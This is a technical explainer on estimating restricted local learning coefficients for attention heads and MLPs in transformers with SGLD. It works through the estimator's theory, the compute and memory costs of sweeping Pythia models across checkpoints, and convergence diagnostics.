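# The computational cost of estimating restricted learning coefficients for every component of a large language model

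## What a restricted learning coefficient is and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the training data constrain the weights of a neural network. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are such models, so the number of weights, which is in the billions for a large language model, overstates how much the data constrain them. A restricted LLC measures the same thing for one part of a network, with all other weights fixed at their trained values.

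Nearly all current language models are transformers. The parts of interest in a transformer are its attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to later ones, and its MLPs, small feed-forward networks that transform each position separately. A component here means the weights of one head or one MLP. Researchers would like a restricted LLC for every component at every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training). Nobody can calculate this number exactly for a transformer, so they estimate it by repeatedly perturbing a component's weights and running the network each time, then do the same for the next component.

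### The volume of low-loss settings

The loss of a language model is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the trained weights w* sit at a local minimum of the loss, and collect all the nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds that minimum by less than a small threshold ε. They fill a region of weight space with some volume V(ε). (This ε is a loss threshold. The literature uses the same letter for the step size of the sampler described below, which is unrelated.) As the threshold shrinks, the region shrinks with it, and in the simplest case the volume follows a power law:

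V(ε) ∝ ε^λ as ε → 0

The exponent λ is the LLC. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted this definition from Watanabe's work. The full version has an extra factor (−log ε)^(m−1), where m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In the simple case, m equals 1 and the factor disappears.

The exponent is easiest to see one direction at a time. If the loss rises as u² when a weight moves a distance u from its trained value, the loss stays below the threshold ε on an interval |u| < ε^(1/2), so the direction contributes 1/2 to the exponent. If the loss rises this way along all d weights of a network, the volume scales as ε^(d/2) and the LLC is d/2. If the loss rises only as u⁴, the interval widens to |u| < ε^(1/4) and the direction contributes 1/4. A direction along which the loss does not change contributes 0, because the threshold does not affect the interval's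 width. The LLC is therefore a weighted count of the directions along which the loss rises, with less weight on those where it rises more slowly near the trained value. Halving the threshold divides the volume by 2^λ, so the LLC, λ, is also the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting whose loss is below the new threshold.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, illustrate the idea with the two-parameter loss K(u,v) = (u+v)². The data determine only the sum u+v, so raising u and lowering v by the same amount does not change the loss. The settings with K < ε satisfy |u+v| < √ε and form a strip along the line v = −u. The strip is √(2ε) wide, and its length depends only on the size of the neighbourhood considered, so its area scales as ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2.

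Losses do not always split into separate directions like this. Lau and colleagues give the example L = w₁²w₂⁴, where the volume near the origin scales as ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. All second derivatives vanish at the origin, so counting curved directions there would give zero. Trained networks may well contain such points, which is one argument for sampling rather than measuring curvature alone.

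### Restricting the definition to one component

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, extended the definition to parts of a network. They split the weights into V, the weights of the chosen component, and U, all the others, and write the trained weights as (u*, v*). They then freeze u at u* and apply the volume definition to v alone. The volume is now that of the settings of v for which the loss at (u*, v) stays within the threshold, and the exponent describes how fast this volume shrinks as the threshold is lowered. They call this exponent the weight-refined LLC. They also allow the loss to be computed on text other than the training data, which makes it possible to measure, for example, how tightly computer code constrains a given head.

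In the toy loss (u+v)², freezing u at zero leaves v², so v has a restricted LLC of 1/2. Freezing v at zero gives u the same value. These restricted LLCs sum to 1, but the LLC of the pair is 1/2, because u and v can offset each other only when both can vary. Restricted LLCs therefore need not sum to the LLC of the whole network. Each component needs its own measurement, because a single measurement of the whole network cannot be divided into restricted LLCs.

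### From a volume to an average loss

Measuring a volume directly in a space of several million dimensions is hopeless. Lau and colleagues go round the problem through the local free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the total posterior probability mass near w*, before normalization. Watanabe's theory gives its leading terms, for n data points, as n·Lₙ(w*) + λ log n, where Lₙ is the loss on those data. One could recover λ by subtracting the first term and dividing by log n, except that the free energy is itself intractable. Watanabe had also shown, however, that the average of n·Lₙ over a suitably softened posterior has the same leading terms. Put that average in place of the free energy and the estimator follows:

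estimated λ = nβ · (mean loss over the sampled weights − loss at w*)

The factor nβ is the inverse temperature. The sampled weights come from a probability density proportional to

exp( −nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² )

which researchers call a localized, tempered posterior. Its first term favours settings with low loss. The second is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights that keeps the samples close to them, and γ, the localization strength, sets how close. For a restricted LLC, v takes the place of w and the loss becomes that of (u*, v). The intuition is simple enough: if the data pin a component down, small displacements raise the loss a lot, and the estimate is high.

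In the original theory, β equals 1/log n. Later work mostly uses other values because the sampler behaves better with them. Chen and Murfet (2025) point out in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that Watanabe's theorem also covers constant multiples of 1/log n.

For a quadratic loss one can work out the average by hand, and it is worth doing once. Take a single direction along which the loss rises as ½μx², so that μ is its curvature. The density is then a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβμ + γ), and the direction adds

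½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate; Ji and colleagues give the general formula for many directions. If nβμ is much larger than γ, this comes to 1/2, as it should. If μ is zero, it comes to 0. Anywhere in between, the answer depends on the settings of the sampler as well as on the network. In the toy loss (u+v)² the curvature across the strip is 4, and with nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the values that Wang and colleagues used for their transformer, the formula gives about 0.19 where the true LLC is 0.5.

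### The sampler

The samples come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), an algorithm that looks much like ordinary training with noise added. One run of it, a chain, starts at the trained weights and repeats the update

Δw = (ε/2) · [ −nβ·∇Lₘ(w) + γ·(w* − w) ] + η, with η drawn from N(0, ε)

Here ε is the step size, and Lₘ is the loss on a small random batch of m examples. The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, and the second term pulls them back towards w*. The noise η adds independent Gaussian noise of variance ε to every weight at each step. Without it, a chain that began at a minimum would stay there and the estimate would be zero. With it, the weights repeatedly move to higher loss and back down, and the estimator averages how far the loss is above its value at w*.

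Older samplers of this family compute the gradient over the whole dataset at each step, which is infeasible for a language model. SGLD uses only a batch, and Lau and colleagues save more computation by reusing the batch loss, already computed for the gradient, in the average. A step then takes roughly as much compute as a training step. They tested the shortcut on a small network with two hidden layers, comparing it with a standard full-data sampler on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The estimates matched, and SGLD was much faster, with a larger speedup on larger datasets.

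Restricting the estimate to one component changes very little in this procedure. Wang and colleagues project each update, including its noise, onto V by keeping the entries of Δw that belong to the component and setting all others to zero. The rest of the network's weights stay at their trained values. The loss still depends on the whole network, so text has to pass through all the layers at every step, even when only one head's weights are changing.

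### Sixteen heads over the course of training

Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what the individual parts of a network compute, is largely done by hand. A researcher chooses a task and a checkpoint, removes or replaces the output of particular heads, and looks at how the predictions change. Learning coefficients appeal to Ji and colleagues because researchers can repeat the measurement automatically over every component and checkpoint, so a change in the values might indicate when and where a mechanism forms. They add that researchers cannot tell from geometry alone which computation has changed. Wang and colleagues similarly hoped that following heads through training might eventually replace the detailed analysis of each one.

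They studied a small transformer with 16 attention heads in two layers of eight, no MLPs and about 3 million weights, trained for around 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a public text corpus. They estimated the restricted LLC of each head at checkpoints throughout training and plotted one curve per head. Separately, they sorted the heads by function, using attention patterns and the tokens whose prediction worsened most when they removed a head. Two heads attend to the previous token and one to the current token. Two are induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The remaining eleven, which they call multigram heads, mainly help to predict common combinations of tokens such as set phrases, dates or matching brackets.

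The curves start out alike and then separate, and heads with the same function tend to have curves with similar heights, shapes and turning points. In the second layer, the multigram heads that had memorized more combinations ended with higher values, while the induction heads, whose behaviour a short rule can describe, ended lower. The two induction heads ended with nearly equal values on general text. On computer code, their curves diverged and their turning points were several thousand training steps apart, which fits the order in which the two heads began to contribute to in-context learning. Wang and colleagues write that they could not have grouped the heads confidently without seeing the curves evolve. Tracking that evolution requires estimates at many checkpoints, which is why the method takes so much computation.

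Wang and colleagues ran four clustering algorithms on the curves, and the results largely agreed with one another and with the functional types. However, when the algorithms divided the first layer into two clusters, they grouped one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads. The researchers chose the number of clusters by eye, and with only eight curves per layer, the usual scores for judging a clustering did not help. They also trained three more copies of the model from different random starts. Clusters fitted to the first run mostly carried over, but in one copy a previous-token head was assigned to the current-token type, and in another the current-token head did not stand out at all.

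They also compared the restricted LLC with measures of curvature and with ablation. The curvature measures gave broadly similar results, but their curves were less stable. Ablation replaces a head's output with zero, its average, or its output on some other input, and records the rise in loss. At the end of training, the third kind of ablation ranked the heads in almost the same order as the restricted LLC did. This agreement supports the LLC as a measurement, since ablation disturbs activations and SGLD disturbs weights. But ablation generally takes less compute, so on this evidence someone who only wants to rank the heads in a finished model has little reason to use sampling. The stronger argument for the LLC is that its curves separated the current-token head and one of the induction heads more clearly than ablation did, though ablation was better at picking out an unusual multigram head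 in the first layer.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

The definition assumes that w* is a minimum of the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of training almost never is, and Wang and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to check. The most visible symptom is a negative estimate, which is impossible for a true LLC and occurs when a chain drifts to parameters with lower loss than w*. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull towards w*, but warn that the first two may explore too little of the neighbourhood and the third can outweigh the gradient.

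Chen and Murfet give a reason the estimates might still be sound. They break the statistics of text into patterns ordered by strength, and argue that a model has almost no gradient towards the weak patterns it cannot yet learn. Under their assumptions, two sampling chains with identical noise, one run on real text and the other on text without those weak patterns, stay close together and give similar estimates. The estimate from real text then describes the loss on the simplified text, for which the checkpoint may be much nearer to a minimum.

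The proof behind this explanation needs a strong pull, with γ greater than nβ times a bound on how fast the gradient changes. By the one-direction formula above, each direction would then add less than 1/4, whereas a pinned direction should add 1/2. In practice, with nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the condition requires curvatures below about 7, but Wang and colleagues report curvatures of up to roughly 5,000 for their network as a whole. A single head may be flatter, but the theorem does not obviously cover the estimates that people make.

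Ji and colleagues remove the difficulty by changing the loss. They replace the error on the observed tokens with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the checkpoint's predictions to those of the perturbed model. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum of the new loss. The coefficient now describes how tightly the checkpoint's predictions constrain a component's weights, whether or not those predictions are good.

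Language models also lack a known learning coefficient to check estimates against. Lau and colleagues could check their estimates for deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrix multiplications with no nonlinear steps between them, because a theorem by Aoyagi gives the exact coefficients. The estimates tracked the theoretical values in networks of up to 100 million weights. This is good evidence that the method can work on large networks, although the test covered whole networks rather than components, and their architecture is far simpler than a transformer's. For ResNet18, an image classifier, they had no true value and compared only relative ones. It is also still a conjecture that the Gaussian pull leaves the coefficient unchanged.

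Wang and colleagues do not vouch for the absolute values of their estimates in transformers, but they believe that a head with a higher estimate than another also has the higher true value. Their evidence is indirect: the estimates agree with function and ablation in their 16 heads. The quadratic formula shows how the ordering could be wrong. Suppose one component has ten directions of curvature 1 and another has four directions of curvature 100. Their true coefficients are 5 and 2, but with nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the estimates are about 0.65 and 1.9, in the opposite order. Sixteen heads of the same size in one small model may be alike enough to avoid this problem. The assumption is less safe when comparing a head with an MLP that has many times its weights, or checkpoints whose curvature differs greatly.

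## The arithmetic of a full sweep

A sweep estimates a restricted LLC for every component at every checkpoint. Call each pair of component and checkpoint a cell. Every cell needs its own sampling run, so the total cost is a product:

cost = components × checkpoints × chains × steps × tokens per step × operations per token

The first two factors give the number of cells, and the next three give the number of tokens the network processes per cell. The last factor depends on the size of the network and is easy to derive.

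Nearly all the computation in a transformer is multiplication by weight matrices. Each of the N weights takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which computes gradients, performs two products of the same size for every matrix. One gives the gradient with respect to the layer's input, which the layer below needs, and the other gives the gradient with respect to the weights. This adds about 4N operations, for a total of about 6N per token. The count leaves out attention's comparison of each token with the earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. In a network shaped like Pythia-1B, the model discussed below, this step adds about 1% for strings of 128 tokens and up to 17% for strings of 2,048.

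Training costs about 6N operations per token as well, so dividing one cost by the other removes N:

sweep cost / training cost = (cells × tokens per cell) / training tokens

A network with ten times the weights needs ten times the compute for each sampling step and each training step. Model size therefore affects the sweep's compute as a fraction of training compute only through the number of components, since larger models usually have more layers and heads.

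The fraction is convenient, but it measures the sweep's compute only relative to training. If a developer trained the same network on ten times as much text, the fraction would fall to a tenth of its value, though the sweep would need the same compute. The fraction also makes the sweep look a little more affordable than it is, because the people who want to run one often could not pay for the training.

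### Pythia-1B

The natural test case is the family of open language models released in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) for research on how models develop during training. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. All were trained on their text in the same order, over 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens each, or 299,892,736,000 tokens in total. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: the initial weights, ten from the first 512 steps, and one from every 1,000th step.

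Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP. That gives 144 components and, over 154 checkpoints, 22,176 cells. Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on all of them, using a task in which the model has to predict the next closing bracket in a string of nested brackets. Each cell received two chains of 160 updates, and each update used a batch of 8 strings of 128 tokens. The budget is then

2 × 160 × 8 × 128 = 327,680 tokens per cell

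22,176 × 327,680 ≈ 7.27 billion tokens for the sweep

7.27 billion / 299.9 billion ≈ 2.4% of the training compute

This result and the other percentages and GPU-hours for sweeps in this section are calculated from the published settings, not measured running times. The result is so small because the 144 components at a single checkpoint use about 47 million tokens in total, as much text as 22.5 training steps, and the next checkpoint is usually 1,000 steps away.

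The formula counts every token that passes through the network, including repeated tokens and tokens that do not contribute to the loss. Ji and colleagues drew all their batches from the same 128 strings, which total 16,384 tokens, and each chain went through the whole set ten times. They computed the loss only at the 5,475 positions followed by a closing bracket. The other two thirds of the positions took just as much compute per token.

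The 2.4% also covers only part of what they ran. They repeated the sweep for a second version of the task with fewer types of bracket, and in both versions they also sampled each complete layer and the whole network, with somewhat longer chains. All of the runs together used about 16.5 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the training compute. At 210 updates per chain, estimating the LLC of the whole network at all 154 checkpoints takes about 66 million tokens per task version, or 0.02% of the training compute. Estimating a curve for every component takes about 110 times as many tokens as estimating one for the whole network.

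Biderman and colleagues report that training Pythia-1B took 4,830 A100 GPU-hours, or about 17,200 tokens per second on each GPU. If the sampler ran at that rate, the sweep of components for one version of the task would take 117 GPU-hours, or about five days on a single GPU. Everything described in the previous paragraph would take about 265 GPU-hours.

The assumed speed is probably too high. Pythia was trained in 16-bit arithmetic, while the sweep ran in 32-bit, which is slower on this hardware. Each GPU also handled 32,768 tokens per step during training, compared with 1,024 in a sampling batch, and small batches tend to leave part of a GPU idle. Some of this slowdown is offset because a sampler with small batches can keep its intermediate results in memory. The Pythia training code discarded them to save memory and recomputed them in the backward pass, which added roughly one forward pass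 of computation. Even if the sweep needed five times the estimated GPU time, a university laboratory with a few GPUs could still run it.

A sweep is also much easier to spread over many machines than a training run. Each training step depends on the result of the one before, and the 64 GPUs that trained Pythia-1B had to exchange gradients throughout. The sweep consists of 44,352 independent chains of 160 steps each. Someone with many idle GPUs could finish it in an afternoon, or run the cells in any order over several months.

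### How the number of heads changes the cost

With the same budget of 327,680 tokens per cell, sweeps of the Pythia models require the following compute. To estimate GPU-hours, we assume the sampler runs at the training speed Biderman and colleagues achieved for each model size.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Components | Share of training compute | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 54 | 0.9% | 5 |
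| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 156 | 2.6% | 27 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 408 | 6.9% | 174 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 144 | 2.4% | 117 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 408 | 6.9% | 489 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,056 | 17.8% | 2,530 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,056 | 17.8% | 5,950 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 1,476 | 24.8% | 17,960 |

Pythia-12B has 36 layers, each with 40 heads and one MLP, which gives 1,476 components and 227,304 cells. A sweep would take about a quarter of the model's training compute. This fraction is ten times that for Pythia-1B because Pythia-12B has ten times as many components. The sweep would take about 150 times as many GPU-hours as one of Pythia-1B, since each token also passes through a network with far more weights.

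Pythia-1B takes relatively little compute to sweep for its size because it has only eight heads per layer, each correspondingly large, while the 410M and 1.4B models have 16. A sweep of Pythia-410M would take more GPU-hours, although the network is less than half the size. With 16 heads per layer, Pythia-1B would have 272 components and the fraction would be 4.6%. The number of heads in a layer has little effect on how much computation the layer performs, but it determines how many separate estimates a sweep needs. Pythia-1B's parameter count alone is therefore a poor basis for extrapolating the compute needed for larger sweeps.

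The table also assumes that 327,680 tokens work as well for a head in Pythia-12B as for one in Pythia-1B. Even for Pythia-1B, that number is enough only if the chains converge quickly enough, which can't be determined from the token count alone.

### A budget from a smaller model

Researchers who study small transformers often sample for much longer. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC of whole networks with 2.65 million weights. Each network had learned to infer a linear relationship from examples in its input. For each estimate, they ran 8 chains of 4,000 steps with 1,024 sequences per batch, and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each chain as burn-in.

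The times Carroll and colleagues report allow a rough check on the compute formula. Training took 150,000 steps at a batch size of 1,024, or 153.6 million sequences. One LLC estimate uses 8 × 4,000 × 1,024, or about 32.8 million sequences, which is 21% of that. Since training took 3 to 4 hours on a TPU, Google's chip for machine learning, an estimate should take 0.6 to 0.9 hours. Carroll and colleagues report on the order of one TPU-hour per training run. This agrees well with the formula if it covers only the estimate for the fully trained network, on which their main argument rests, but poorly if it also covers the curves they plot over the course of training.

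Suppose someone applied this budget to Pythia-1B, with strings of 128 tokens as before:

8 × 4,000 × 1,024 × 128 ≈ 4.19 billion tokens per cell

That is 12,800 times the budget of Ji and colleagues. Over 22,176 cells, it comes to about 93 trillion tokens, or 310 times the training compute of Pythia-1B. At the training speed assumed above, the sweep would need about 1.5 million A100-hours. Biderman and colleagues put the training compute for their whole project at 544,280 A100-hours, including preliminary models they later replaced.

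Under this budget, a single cell uses as much text as 2,000 training steps, twice the usual interval between checkpoints. Seventy-two cells would take more compute than training the model. Using only the last checkpoint would still leave 144 cells, which would take about twice the training compute, or 9,700 GPU-hours. One estimate for the entire network at that checkpoint would take only 1.4% of the training compute. The long budget is reasonable for the purpose Carroll and colleagues chose it for, and becomes excessive only when multiplied by the number of cells.

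Most work will presumably use budgets between these. The formula also gives the budget at which a sweep takes as much compute as training did. For Pythia-1B, this is 299.9 billion / 22,176, or about 13.5 million tokens per cell, enough for four chains of 1,000 steps with 26 strings of 128 tokens per batch, for example. For Pythia-12B, it is 1.3 million tokens per cell, only four times the budget in the table.

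Such a plan should list burn-in separately, because a discarded step takes as much compute as a retained one. Steps per cell equal chains × (burn-in + draws), so each additional chain repeats the burn-in. Discarded steps make up 62.5% of the compute used by Carroll and colleagues. A single chain with the same 12,000 draws would need 14,500 steps rather than 32,000, but it would take longer to finish on parallel hardware, and there would be no second chain to compare it with.

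### What freezing the other weights saves

So far we have counted 6N operations per token for every step, as if the sampler updated the whole network. When all but one component is frozen, a well-written program can avoid much of this work.

The first saving is in the backward pass, which can skip the gradients for frozen weights because those weights are not updated. This removes almost a third of the 6N and leaves about 4N. The remaining computation consists of the forward pass and propagating the gradient back from the output to the component, where the backward pass can stop.

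The second saving concerns the layers below the component. Their weights are fixed and nothing above them can affect them, so they produce the same activations (the vectors that pass from layer to layer) each time a given string comes round. The program can compute these activations once, store them, and begin each later step at the component's own layer. For a component in layer ℓ of a network with L layers, counting from zero, the cost per token becomes

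4N × (L − ℓ) / L

Averaged over the 16 layers of Pythia-1B, this is 4N × 17/32, or about 2.1N, which is smaller than 6N by a factor of 2.8. The network's final matrix, which turns the last vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary, reduces the saving because every step has to go through it, and it has about an eighth as many weights as the 16 layers together. Including it lowers the factor to about 2.6. The sweep would then take roughly 0.9% of training compute instead of 2.4%, and about 45 GPU-hours instead of 117.

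The saving varies widely by layer. A head in the top layer has almost nothing above it, so each step takes about one-ninth as much compute as before. Perturbing a head in layer 0 changes the input of every later layer, so all of them must run again at every step. The only saving there comes from skipping the gradients of the frozen weights, which reduces compute by a factor of 1.5. The lowest five layers account for about half of the remaining compute. For some questions, these are also the layers of most interest. Ji and colleagues identified 26 components involved in matching brackets, and 17 of them were in the first six layers.

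Ji and colleagues used stored activations in a related measurement, in which they displaced a component along fixed random directions and recorded the change in the predictions. They give the computation for each pair of opposite displacements in layer ℓ as proportional to 1 + 35(16 − ℓ)/16. This is 36 units in layer 0 and about 3 in layer 15, with an average of 19.6, so storing the activations nearly halved the work. This pattern is consistent with the argument above, although an SGLD step has a different mix of forward and backward passes.

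Pythia's parallel design reduces the computation slightly further. In most transformers, a layer's MLP receives the output of that layer's heads. In the design Biderman and colleagues used, the heads and the MLP receive the same vector and add their outputs to it. Perturbing one head therefore doesn't affect the other seven heads or the MLP in that layer, so a program can store their combined output too. Only the perturbed head and the layers above it have to run again, which reduces the average from 17/32 of the layers to a little over 15/32.

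Storing activations requires one vector per token per layer, with 2,048 numbers per vector in Pythia-1B. For the 16,384 tokens that Ji and colleagues replayed, this comes to 134 megabytes per layer in 32-bit precision and about 2 gigabytes for the whole network. That fits easily on a GPU because the text is so short and repeats. If the longer budget above used fresh strings for every batch, and all eight chains saw the same batches, one layer would require 4.3 terabytes. Storing that much makes little sense, but chains that run side by side can get much the same benefit without it.

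Starting from stored activations can also introduce small numerical errors. In another of their measurements, which perturbed pairs of components, Ji and colleagues required the program to reproduce the unperturbed predictions to within 10⁻¹⁰. Two cells failed this check when they started from stored activations, so the researchers recomputed them from the bottom of the network. Errors this small hardly matter to SGLD, which deliberately adds much larger random noise, but the same check would also catch incorrectly stored activations.

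### Memory, storage and loading

Restriction helps most with the memory that the sampler itself needs. A straightforward SGLD program holds four numbers for each weight it moves: the current value, the trained value towards which the chain is pulled back, the gradient and the noise. A head in Pythia-1B has 2,097,920 weights, so sampling it takes about 34 megabytes in 32-bit precision. An MLP has 33,564,672 weights and takes about 540 megabytes, and the full network would take 16 gigabytes. But the compute per step is nearly the same for a head and for the MLP beside it, because the text has to pass through the same layers above in both cases.

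The difference is larger still in Pythia-12B. Its 40 heads per layer are narrow, and each has about 2.6 million weights, only a quarter more than a head in Pythia-1B. The frozen weights are the memory problem. The model's twelve billion weights take 48 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, more than the 40 gigabytes on the A100s that Biderman and colleagues used. In 16-bit precision they take only 24 gigabytes. Biderman and colleagues had to split the model over four GPUs for training, since training also stores a gradient and several other numbers for every weight. A restricted sampler needs none of these for the frozen weights, so one GPU would be enough if 16-bit precision is acceptable for them.

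Storing and loading the checkpoints is inconvenient but manageable. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of Pythia-1B occupies about 2 gigabytes, and all 154 occupy about 310 gigabytes. For Pythia-12B the total is 3.7 terabytes. The program doesn't have to keep them all on disk if it downloads one checkpoint, runs all 144 components on it, and deletes it before fetching the next. Between components, it only has to restore the weights that the last chain perturbed. At the assumed speed, the 144 components occupy a GPU for about 46 minutes for each checkpoint, while reading 2 gigabytes from a local disk takes seconds. A program that ran one component on every checkpoint before moving to the next component would have to load a checkpoint 22,176 times and read about 45 terabytes.

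The estimator needs only the loss at each step of a chain. For a single sweep of Pythia-1B, these losses come to about 7 million numbers, or less than 30 megabytes, while the weights of every draw, at 60 draws per chain, would fill about 60 terabytes. The losses are well worth saving because they allow new analyses without more sampling. Ji and colleagues used theirs to test whether it matters which updates one averages over. They had saved losses for about 93% of their runs, but the missing ones included the final checkpoint of their main task, so the comparison could not cover that checkpoint.

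### Running several heads on one batch

All components could in principle use the same text. One backward pass would then give the gradients of all 144 components at the first step, because every chain starts at the trained weights. From the second step on, each chain has different weights and needs its own loss and gradient.

Perturbing several heads in the same pass would give an estimate for the group, which does not determine the restricted LLC of each head.

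Chains for different heads in the same layer can also share a batch. For example, with eight heads and two chains per head, the program runs 8 strings through the lower layers once, then makes 16 copies of the resulting activations, one for each chain. In the heads' layer, each copy passes through its chain's perturbed version of one head and the ordinary version of everything else. The copies then continue through the upper layers as one large batch, because the weights there are the same for every chain. The backward pass works the same way and produces a separate gradient for each perturbed head.

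Each copy still has to go through all the upper layers, so the number of operations there does not change. The lower layers, however, run once instead of 16 times, which gives most of the benefit of stored activations without storing them and works with fresh text. The program also uses the hardware better, because a pass now contains 16,384 tokens instead of 1,024. The larger number is half of what each GPU handled per step when Pythia-1B was trained, which makes the speed assumed earlier more plausible. Chains that perturb the whole network cannot be combined like this, because each would need its own copy of a billion weights.

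Sharing text also affects the statistics. Ji and colleagues gave the two chains of each cell the same batches in the same order. The chains therefore differ only because of the sampler's random noise, and their agreement is no evidence that other strings would give the same estimate. Shared batches help when comparing two heads, because an unusually difficult batch tends to raise the loss for both, and part of its effect cancels in the difference.

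## How long the sampler must run and how it is tuned

A sweep is practical only if short chains are good enough, and that depends on how quickly the sampler explores the neighbourhood of the trained weights.

A chain starts at w*, where the loss is at or near its lowest, so the losses from its first steps are too low to represent the neighbourhood. Researchers usually discard these steps as burn-in. Even after burn-in, successive draws are similar because each step moves the weights only slightly, so a thousand of them carry much less information than a thousand independent draws.

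### Steep directions and slow directions

One can work out both effects for a single direction along which the loss rises as ½μx². There, an SGLD step amounts to

x(next) = a·x + noise, with a = 1 − ε(nβμ + γ)/2

where ε is again the step size. The correlation between two draws s steps apart is a^s. For small steps, it falls to about a third after 2/(ε(nβμ + γ)) steps, and a safe burn-in lasts several times as long.

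A larger step size shortens this time but distorts the samples. The variance of x should be 1/(nβμ + γ), but the finite step multiplies it by 1/(1 − ε(nβμ + γ)/4). When ε(nβμ + γ) reaches 4, each step overshoots so far that the chain diverges. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size for the whole component, and at that step size the flattest directions take the longest to explore.

For example, with Wang and colleagues' settings of nβ = 30 and γ = 200, and their largest curvature of about 5,000, ε must be about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to keep the distortion in the steepest direction below 10%. The correlation along a direction with almost no curvature then takes about 4,100 steps to fall to a third. The loss may be less steep for a single head, which would permit larger steps.

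A perfectly flat direction adds nothing to the loss, so the chain could explore it slowly without affecting the estimate. Slightly curved directions matter because a component has millions of weights, and many small contributions can make up much of the estimate. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found no gap in the curvatures that would separate a few steep directions from a flat remainder, so there is no obvious curvature below which the slow directions could be ignored.

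The calculation also assumes that curvature stays the same as the weights move. For the loss w₁²w₂², the curvature along w₁ is 2w₂², which is zero at the origin but increases as the chain moves away from it along w₂. A step size that is safe at the trained weights can therefore become too large later in the chain.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains that the usual convergence proofs for SGLD also do not cover such landscapes, because the proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance. In a deep linear network with N layers, fitted by squared error, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows too fast. Earlier theorems show that the full-data version of the algorithm diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly. Local chains still often give accurate estimates in practice, and no theory yet explains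 why.

The chains in the Pythia-1B sweep were far from settling. For each head, Ji and colleagues used ε = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, nβ = 1.77 and γ = 0.012. With these settings, the pull towards the trained weights would take about 6.7 million steps to confine a flat direction, but each chain ran for 160 steps. By the formula above, only directions with curvature over about 280 could settle in that time. Along flatter directions, the variance of the displacement keeps growing by about ε per step.

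### R-hat and effective sample size

Researchers can't see directly whether a chain has settled, so they look for signs that it hasn't. The R-hat statistic compares several chains. Take n draws from each chain and record one number per draw, usually the loss. Let W be the average of the variances within the chains, and B the variance of the chains' means. Then

R-hat = √( [ (n − 1)/n · W + B ] / W )

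If the chains have explored the same region thoroughly, their means nearly agree, the between-chain variance B is small, and R-hat is close to 1. If each chain has stayed in its own region, B and R-hat are larger. The modern version cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so a steady drift also raises R-hat. It uses the ranks of the values, so a few extreme losses cannot dominate the result.

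The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would determine the average equally well. For N draws in total, it is

N / (1 + 2·(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

where ρₛ is the correlation between draws s steps apart. If the correlation is a^s, as in the single-direction example, this simplifies to N(1 − a)/(1 + a). With a = 0.99, a thousand draws are worth about five independent ones. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the draws divided by the square root of the effective sample size.

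For their more careful measurements, Ji and colleagues required four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size of at least 400. At an R-hat of 1.01, the chain means vary by roughly a seventh of the spread within a chain. An effective sample size of 400 makes the standard error 5% of that spread. The SGLD sweep kept 120 draws after burn-in, 60 from each of two chains, so its effective sample size would have been well below 400 even if all the draws had been independent.

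R-hat is less informative for SGLD than for samplers whose chains start far apart. All SGLD chains start at w*, so two of them may give similar results because neither has moved far from it. Even chains that are steadily moving away from w* can have nearly equal losses at every step, because random differences average out over millions of directions. Comparing the first half of each chain with the second half would reveal this shared drift, which comparing only complete chains would miss.

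### Published budgets and what short chains preserve

Sampling budgets vary widely, and the smallest network in the table below has the longest chains. The settings in the first row come from Carroll and colleagues, and the rest come from Ji and colleagues. The Metropolis samplers, which add an accept-or-reject test to each step, always used the full set of strings.

| Measurement | Weights in network | Chains | Burn-in + draws per chain | Strings per step |
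|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-regression transformer, SGLD, whole network | 2.65 million | 8 | 2,500 + 1,500 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-1B, SGLD, one head or MLP | 1 billion | 2 | 100 + 60 | 8 |
| Pythia-1B, SGLD, one layer | 1 billion | 2 | 120 + 60 | 8 |
| Pythia-1B, SGLD, whole network | 1 billion | 2 | 150 + 60 | 8 |
| Pythia-1B, Metropolis without gradients, one component | 1 billion | 4 | 256 + 512 | 128 |
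| Pythia-1B, Metropolis with gradients, one component | 1 billion | 4 | 1,024 + 1,024 | full set |

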